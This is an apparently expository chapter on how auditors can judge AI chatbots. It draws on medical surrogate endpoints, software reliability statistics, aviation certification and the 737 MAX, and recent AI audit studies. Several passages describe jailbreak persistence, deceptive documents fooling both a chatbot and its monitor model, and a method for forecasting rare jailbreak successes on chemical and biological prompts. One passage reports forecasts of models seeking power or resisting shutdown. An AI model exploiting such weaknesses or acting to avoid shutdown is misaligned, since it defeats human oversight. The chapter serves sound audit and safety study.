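Extra heartbeats really did predict death, so a statistician who checked the correlation would have approved the surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter condition. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the risk of the outcome:

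P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, because otherwise the equation would hold for an irrelevant measurement such as shoe size. Together, the conditions mean that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

Suppose 5% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of patients with few. A drug that suppresses the extra beats should cut deaths in the first group from 5% to 2%, if the change in beats accounts for the drug's whole effect on deaths. But if the drug also causes a fatal heart rhythm in 6% of these patients, about 8% will die. The correlation between extra beats and death among untreated patients is real, but it can't be used to predict the drug's other effects.

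A surrogate can be good for comparing some treatments and useless for comparing others. In Prentice's lung cancer example, smoking histories might be a fair surrogate for comparing two educational programs that discourage smoking, but not for comparing two drugs meant to prevent cancer in smokers.

It is difficult to prove that a surrogate meets Prentice's condition, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers now more often collect many trials and ask whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Statisticians summarise the answer as R², which is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing. Buyse and colleagues report these values:

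| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, in breast cancer | Survival without recurrence or similar events | 12 | 0.03 |
| Survival without recurrence, in HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 | 0.85 |
| Time until advanced bowel cancer grows, older trials | Survival | 10 | 0.98 |
| The same, more recent analysis | Survival | 22 | 0.46 |

The first row is the most useful for auditors. Patients with no cancer left at surgery had recurrences and similar events at less than half the rate of patients with some remaining. But treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably improve long-term results.

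Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations, and each could apply to a chatbot. First, a treatment may affect survival other than through the surrogate, as in CAST. The bank might reduce pricing errors by shortening the chatbot's answers, but this could also remove warnings about fees. Second, another factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Customers with higher incomes may ask clearer questions, get better answers and repay more often, even if the answers make no difference to repayment. Third, doctors may respond to the surrogate by giving more aggressive treatment to patients who still have cancer. Bank staff might likewise telephone every customer whose conversation scored badly, and so prevent the harm that the score would have predicted.

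The bowel cancer rows show that a surrogate can also become less reliable over time. It worked well when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, but much less well once doctors had better drugs to try next.

An AI auditor could use a version of the many-trials test, with updates to the system in place of drugs. If the bank has updated its chatbot 12 times, the auditor can check whether the updates that raised the advice score most also reduced missed payments most. Twelve updates would give only weak evidence, because interest rates and customers change too. The evidence would be stronger if the bank had kept a random group of customers on the old version each time.

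### How drug regulators live with imperfect surrogates

Drug regulators accept surrogates that might be wrong because patients with serious illnesses can't always wait for a longer trial. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out properly.

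The "reasonably likely" standard can be easy to meet. The FDA accepts the absence of cancer at surgery as a surrogate for accelerated approval in breast cancer, despite the R² of 0.03, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this approach statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable.

Follow-up can be very slow. In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the original trial, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, and the FDA took this as a sign that their babies would be healthier. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, showed no reduction in early births and no improvement in the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, the manufacturer contested the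 proposal, and the agency held a hearing two years later. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it and four years after the trial's results. In December 2022, Congress had changed the law to speed up withdrawals and let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

The FDA also collects reports of side effects after approval. A company must report a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it, and doctors and patients can send in reports too. These reports are good at revealing unusual events, such as liver failure in healthy young people, but much worse at revealing an increase in something common. Going by the CAST figures, a doctor with 20 heart attack survivors would have expected about 0.7 deaths in 10 months if none took flecainide and 1.7 if all did. One extra death would not have looked suspicious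 among patients with bad hearts, so the problem was found only by comparing patients on the drug with a placebo group.

AI companies also release products based on proxies, but the White House accord and the laws in Illinois, California and New York do not require anyone to run the equivalent of a confirmatory trial. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, but it does not require a comparison group.

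### The FDA's test for AI models: credible for what?

Drug companies increasingly use AI to produce evidence for regulators, so the FDA has had to consider when to believe a model's output. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, proposes assessing whether there is enough evidence to trust a model in a stated "context of use" (a particular role in answering a particular question), rather than whether the model is good in general.

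The company first states the question and the context of use, then assesses the risk of relying on the model. DiMe, a digital medicine society, explains that this risk combines the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. The company then plans tests to match the risk, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

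In one of the draft's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. If the model alone decides, its influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model needs strong evidence to support it. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, add other safeguards, give the model less influence or abandon that use.

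An AI auditor could work the same way. The auditor might find the bank's chatbot credible for quoting interest rates, which customers see again in the contract, but not for telling people whether they can afford a loan. A single certificate for the chatbot would hide that difference. Under the FDA's method, however, someone still has to choose the metric, and a model that predicted healthcare costs could pass if the company described its context of use as predicting costs.

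In mid-2026, the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the document as a 2025 draft. The drug centre's latest agenda has 85 planned guidance documents, with AI among the topics, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more*. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

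### Which AI metrics anyone has checked against harm

Researchers have put few AI audit metrics through a test like CAST. The best-studied metrics are for systems that predict something about a person, because researchers can wait and see what happens. They have compared COMPAS scores with arrests over the following two years, and healthcare scores with later illness. Even then, the measured outcome may be another proxy, since police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. There is no good evidence on whether tools with higher impact ratios lead to less discrimination.

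A metric can also exaggerate harm. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, cite a study in which audits of a child welfare tool overstated racial bias because caseworkers followed its recommendations selectively. In another study, judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so an audit of its scores would reveal little about what happened to defendants.

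Developers and auditors often rely on benchmarks to evaluate chatbots. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half tried to measure abstract properties, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Such methods matter because the difference between scores of 91% and 90% on 200 questions is two answers, which could easily be luck. The review covers published research, so it doesn't assess the private tests of AI companies and auditors.

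More recent work suggests that the problem has spread to AI agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that AI evaluators still pay little attention to construct validity, and cites evidence that tests of agents do not support the productivity claims people base on them.

Many benchmarks now use another AI model to mark the answers, which can add errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic ones, which make it invalid. An auditor can average several attempts if an AI judge marks the same answer differently each time, but averaging won't help if the judge always gives longer answers higher marks. The auditor may then certify the chatbot with the longest answers as the most helpful.

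A benchmark can also measure a model accurately and still fail to predict what people get from it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Given the cases directly, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. An auditor who tested only the models would have missed this gap. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what users forget to mention.

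### Why an audit conclusion expires

Even a valid metric describes the system only as it was during the period audited. The loan chatbot's auditor gave an opinion on the six months to 31 August 2026. If the bank's supplier replaced the underlying model in September, the opinion a customer reads in October does not cover the chatbot then in use.

The software around the model can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank reorganises its price database, the chatbot may start quoting last year's rates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that most AI systems combine several models with data sources and other software, so testing one model gives a limited view of the whole system.

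A change in users is the easiest to miss, because nobody has altered the product. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of students and 1% of everyone else, and the criteria allow an error rate of 2%. When 5% of users are students, the overall rate is 1.45% and the chatbot passes. If the bank then advertises at universities and the share of students rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 4.6% and the chatbot would fail.

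An audit report could list the changes that would make its conclusion out of date, such as a new model or a new group of customers. Scheduled retests, like the quarterly ones under AIUC-1, limit how long an outdated conclusion can last. Both measures could miss a gradual change between tests.

Monitoring can catch a rise in errors. If the bank checked 400 random conversations a week, it would expect about six errors a week before the university campaign and 18 after it, so staff should notice within a week or two. But if each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat monitoring as a statistical problem and estimate the risk that a system is breaking its limits, instead of reporting a pass or fail. They also note that the correct answers may arrive late or never. The bank won't know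 for two years which of this month's loans will default, so it may have to track missed first payments instead, which would be another surrogate.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to monitor. For example, a customer might report that the chatbot recommended a loan in the name of her dead husband. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, as with complaints about hiring tools in New York.

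Reports about AI can also miss harms that people attribute to other causes, just as reports about flecainide would have missed the deaths it caused. People who can't repay a loan usually blame themselves, their employer or the interest rate, and may not think to report a chatbot they spoke to a year earlier. The bank could find out whether the chatbot was responsible by sending a random tenth of its customers to human advisers and comparing the share of each group that later misses payments.

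## Failures too rare to test for: lessons from aviation

A bank can find a harm as common as missed payments by comparing two groups of customers. That kind of comparison won't reveal a failure that occurs in one chatbot conversation in a million, even though a very popular chatbot will produce it many times a day. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem since aircraft began to depend on software, because they want some failures to be rarer than any practical test could show.

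### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor draws *n* conversations at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor then works out how high *p* could be before a clean sample became an unlikely stroke of luck, with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

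For a large sample this is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. It means that the sample can't rule out a failure rate that high, though the actual rate may be lower.

| Conversations checked, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
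| 100 | About 3% | 3 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The loan chatbot's auditor planned to read 2,000 conversations. Even if all of them were fine, there could still be as many as 1,500 failures among the million conversations the bank's chatbot holds in a year. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the auditor would need three million conversations without a failure, which would take one full-time reviewer about 28 years at a minute each. If the reviewer found a single failure among them, the auditor could only rule out rates above about 1.6 in a million (4.7 divided by the number of conversations read).

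A hundred failures a day may be acceptable if the system is misquoting a fee, but not if it is giving people working instructions for a nerve agent.

### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

The formula assumes the trials are independent. A developer might reach three million trials by running 3,000 questions 1,000 times each, which is good evidence about those 3,000 questions. But if a failure depends on an unusual wording, the developer has tried only 3,000 wordings. The upper bound on the share of wordings that cause the failure is then one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million that three million independent trials would give.

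The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and that nobody then knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The problem is worse for a chatbot because some of its users are trying to make it fail. A random sample of last month's conversations does not represent a fraudster who tries one trick after another until something works.

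The failure rate must also stay the same. If the bank's supplier updates the model every month, each version handles only about 83,000 of the bank's conversations. An auditor who read them all and found no failures could not get the upper bound on that version's failure rate below about one in 28,000.

Finally, somebody has to recognise a failure when it occurs. An AI model can now read the conversations, so needing three million of them is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. But if the model detects only half of the failures, the auditor needs six million conversations without a detected failure to support the same claim. If it never detects some kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong statement about tax, no number of conversations can show that such failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same change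 in conventional software. Cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the checking of results could be trusted.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". This means a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Even a risk this small adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the example of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At one failure in a billion hours, a given system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in that time, and an aircraft has many such systems.

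By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, demonstrating this rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

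A long record without failures is weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't close the gap either. In the same paper's data from tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and those that remain rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches every jailbreak (a prompt that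 gets around a model's safeguards) its testers find will probably see similarly diminishing returns.

Engineers also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. In experiments the gain was much smaller, because different teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for every team. AI developers who use one model to monitor another should expect the same problem. A document that deceives the bank's chatbot may well deceive the model checking its answers, especially if both models come from the same supplier.

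### Checking how engineers built the software

Since regulators can't measure the software's failure rate, they look at how engineers developed it. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each by its worst effect. They then have to produce more evidence for software that could cause worse failures. Regulators in the US and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C for this. The classes influence where the effort goes, much as materiality does in a financial audit.

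| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | DO-178C software level | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition must be shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision goes both ways |
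| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement runs |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program may open a cargo door only if the aircraft is on the ground and the crew has pressed a button. At level C, tests that run each line of code are enough. At level A, the engineers must show that the door opens when both conditions hold and stays shut when either one alone fails. They must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Someone other than the author must verify much of this work. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 requires far less, because it covers how a company manages its AI work in general.

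The failure rates in the table are for hardware and for the system as a whole, and nobody calculates a rate for the software. The standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not tell anyone how often a program will fail. In 2011 they recalled paraphrasing the position of the standard's previous edition as: a very low failure rate is necessary, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some people called this a caricature. But in their 1993 paper they also calculated the odds for a development method with a perfect record. If we start with no opinion about the method and it has succeeded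 on all *n* projects so far, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the next program misses its target.

Littlewood and Strigini also offer a partial reply. Careful development aims to remove all faults, so it is evidence that a program might be perfect, and a perfect program never fails however long it runs. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and tests show that even a faulty version would fail at most once in 10,000 hours. The chance of failure in any given hour is then at most 1% of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. Over the program's whole life, the chance of any failure stays at or below 1%, because there is a 99% chance that it has no dangerous faults. The weak point is the regulator's 99% confidence, which depends on how well careful development works.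 Littlewood and Strigini complain that, after 20 years, engineers had collected little hard evidence of how well their recommended practices worked.

Aviation's record suggests that the process works better than anyone could have proved in advance. In the five years to 2019, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilots, maintenance crews and accident investigators also contributed to that record, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to the software standard.

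The reply does not work for a chatbot. Large language models are known to make mistakes, so the probability that one is perfect is zero, and good practice cannot raise it. The reply could work for simple software around the model. If the bank wants to be sure that its chatbot never sends a customer to a fake payment page, it can write a short program that blocks every link except those on a fixed list, and an engineer can check that program line by line.

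### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On 29 October 2018 and again on 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

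The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the aircraft in 2017. After the crashes, it asked NASA and nine foreign authorities to join it in reviewing that approval. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Several other official bodies also investigated.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It based this on the assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot who felt a heavy force on the controls would act immediately, for example by re-trimming (moving the stabiliser back). If pilots do that, an unintended activation is a nuisance. Regulators do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they do allow a system whose failure is classed as "major" to depend on one sensor, as MCAS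 did.

In the accidents, the pilots faced several alarms at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. FAA guidance had allowed those assumptions without clearly explaining how to account for multiple alerts. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, blamed a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and what these crews faced, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

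Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The limit on each movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says MCAS went from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. The review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard and safety assessments to reflect the changes, and that nobody had identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload.

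Reviewers had several chances to notice the problem. Because the MAX was an update, the rules required a new assessment only of the changed parts and whatever they affected, and some of the applicable requirements dated from 1967. Boeing and the FAA followed this procedure, but it did not deal well with the combined effect of changes. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. It also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that sets pilot training requirements was not fully aware of the system.

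The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is common worldwide, and the review did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for checking it. There were also signs that the Boeing employees doing the checks were under undue pressure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

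People died because one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down again and again while a startled crew was still working out what was wrong. That possibility dropped out of the scope of review at the hazard assessment, when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond at once. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited relying on a single sensor. Later reviewers mostly accepted the assessment or never learned enough about MCAS to question it. DO-178C is good at showing that a program meets its requirements, but stricter checks on the code would probably not have helped, because the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong.

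### What changed after the crashes

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time they measure a steep angle, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The law also gives the FAA more say over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf, and bans managers from interfering with them.

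It is less clear how well the new oversight works. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. But the inspector general doubted whether the FAA, as it was then structured, could identify the next serious risk among the delegated checks. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the work to return the aircraft to service and were meant to check the assumption that had failed in both crashes.

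AI developers make similar assumptions about people. The bank might classify bad loan advice as a minor hazard because it assumes its staff, who decide who gets credit, would notice an unsuitable loan. An auditor can test that by planting 50 unsuitable recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the staff reject. If they approve 30, the bank should treat the hazard as more serious. The bank should also review the classification whenever it gives the chatbot more power, such as by letting it submit applications instead of just explaining loans.

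### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators are still writing rules for systems that learn from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained why this is difficult at a conference of aviation authorities in September. Engineers normally break down the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each part of the software, then check the code against them. With machine learning, the system's behaviour may be hard to specify so fully, and much of it comes from the training data. Tracing every line of code to a requirement would therefore reveal little about what the system will do.

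EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. A developer would have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system on unusual cases and monitor it in service. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human needs a workable role, including training and a way to override the system, which the MCAS crews lacked.

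The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their oversight, but not systems that act with little or no human involvement. It is also limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples or finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA has left generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Aviation doesn't yet have a method for language models that auditors could borrow. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to put the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

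### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a model failed, so if 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of it all end in refusals, the auditor can't tell which came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use the near misses to predict what will happen with many more attempts.

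A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. The researchers estimate each prompt's chance of success in a small test and keep the ten prompts with the highest chances. They convert each chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Under extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

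This table shows a simplified example with invented numbers. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the others come from the line. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, −log *p* halves.

| Prompts tried | −log *p* for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it succeeds on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

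The developer would probably have seen only refusals in the test, but would still learn that someone among the first 100,000 users is likely to find a prompt that works about a third of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off, though the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

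Those tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce them more than half the time. They also forecast, fairly accurately, how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may behave differently when it can act.

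A forecast within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations a day is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so a persistent fraudster is as much a problem for their method as for the 3 ÷ *n* rule. The models they studied date from 2024.

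### Right once, or right every time

Some failures only look rare because testers ask each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question several times.

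The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got every family right when scored on the best of four tries, so they clearly had the ability. Among all 18 models, the gap between the best-of-four score and the consistent score ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

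The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses and these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures, which a loan chatbot may never have to do. The exam's 544 questions are also far too few to estimate a failure rate of one in a million.

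The difference between the two scores still matters for an audit, because a customer may ask a chatbot dozens of questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 54%. In practice, errors cluster on certain questions, so many customers will see none and a few will see the same one repeatedly. The bank required at least 95% of the chatbot's answers to match its price list. A chatbot with scores like those of the best models would pass if the auditor asked each question once, but fail if the auditor asked each question several times and counted only those the chatbot answered correctly every time.

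## What is examined and what auditors can see

Before testing a chatbot, an auditor has to decide what to examine. A bank's loan chatbot, for example, might consist of a language model rented from a supplier, the bank's instructions to that model, a price database, filters that block some answers, and a page on the bank's website. The auditor could test the model by itself, test the finished product as customers use it, or examine the bank as an organisation, including the people who maintain these parts.

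The bank and its supplier then decide how much to show the auditor. An auditor who is only allowed to type questions into the website can learn how the chatbot answers them, but not whether the supplier is using a more dangerous version of the model elsewhere.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company that someone draws from a finding about one part. The finding itself may be correct. They describe four ways this can happen at a frontier developer:

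- The auditor examines the best-behaved product. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier version runs elsewhere.
- The settings change. The same model can behave differently with new instructions, a looser filter or an extra tool, so results from a test set-up may not apply to the product.
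- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm inside an agent that carries out a long chain of steps. The reverse also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model fairly safe.
- The company guards its public service well and its secrets badly. A thief who copies the model's weights can run the model without any of the public product's safeguards.

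The bank's auditor could make the first of these mistakes by testing the chatbot on the website and overlooking the one in the phone app, which might still run on last year's instructions.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole by examining its AI systems, computing hardware and governance (who makes decisions and how). They include hardware because unexplained use of computing power can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

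A favourable report on how a bank manages its AI, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, does not show that its chatbot quotes correct prices, though readers may think it does. An audit of a whole company therefore has to include tests of particular products, and a large developer may have dozens. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only one part of the company, as long as the auditor explains how that part relates to the rest.

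### Audits of systems that measured only models

Aviation engineers have long audited the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for AI audits that do the same. They searched six databases in November 2024, started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of those proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

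The 58 documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, an average of seven per document and 18 in one case. Technical performance was the most common (69%), followed by transparency (57%). Davis and colleagues found only three qualities specific to how parts fit together: compatibility, or whether the parts work with each other (10%); completeness, or whether anything is missing (9%); and oversight, or whether it is clear who has the authority to decide (7%).

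Many of the documents treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. Davis and colleagues give the example of a paper by DeGrave and colleagues that claims to audit AI systems for identifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reports only figures for the models, such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that a model flags. Even if a model flags 95% of melanomas in sharp photographs, a clinic using it could miss many if the nurses take blurred pictures or the doctors ignore the warnings.

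Some failures have nothing to do with how good the model is. Anthropic cut off access to Claude without warning for Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The bank's chatbot could fail in the same way, and an auditor who tested only the supplier's model would miss this risk.

Davis and colleagues compare the 58 documents with aerospace practice, where auditors are independent, follow a standard, and test the whole system for system-level faults. Nearly three-quarters of the AI audits relied on an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. They conclude that the AI audits look more like evaluations than audits. The review covers mostly academic work up to 2024, and under a third of the documents dealt with general-purpose or generative AI, so commercial auditors may do better now.

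### Which Claude gave the wrong election answers?

In autumn 2026, researchers and a developer disagreed about whether a test had measured the right version of a chatbot. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) drew on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

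Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which lets programmers send questions directly to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

Both sides could be right, because the nonprofit made that comparison internally and "comparable" could mean many things. An auditor could settle this by asking Claude the same 300 questions through the API and the website on the same day and publishing both error rates. If Claude got 100 wrong through the API and 95 wrong on the website, Anthropic's objection would hardly matter. If it got only 30 wrong on the website, the study would have overstated the risk to ordinary users of Claude.

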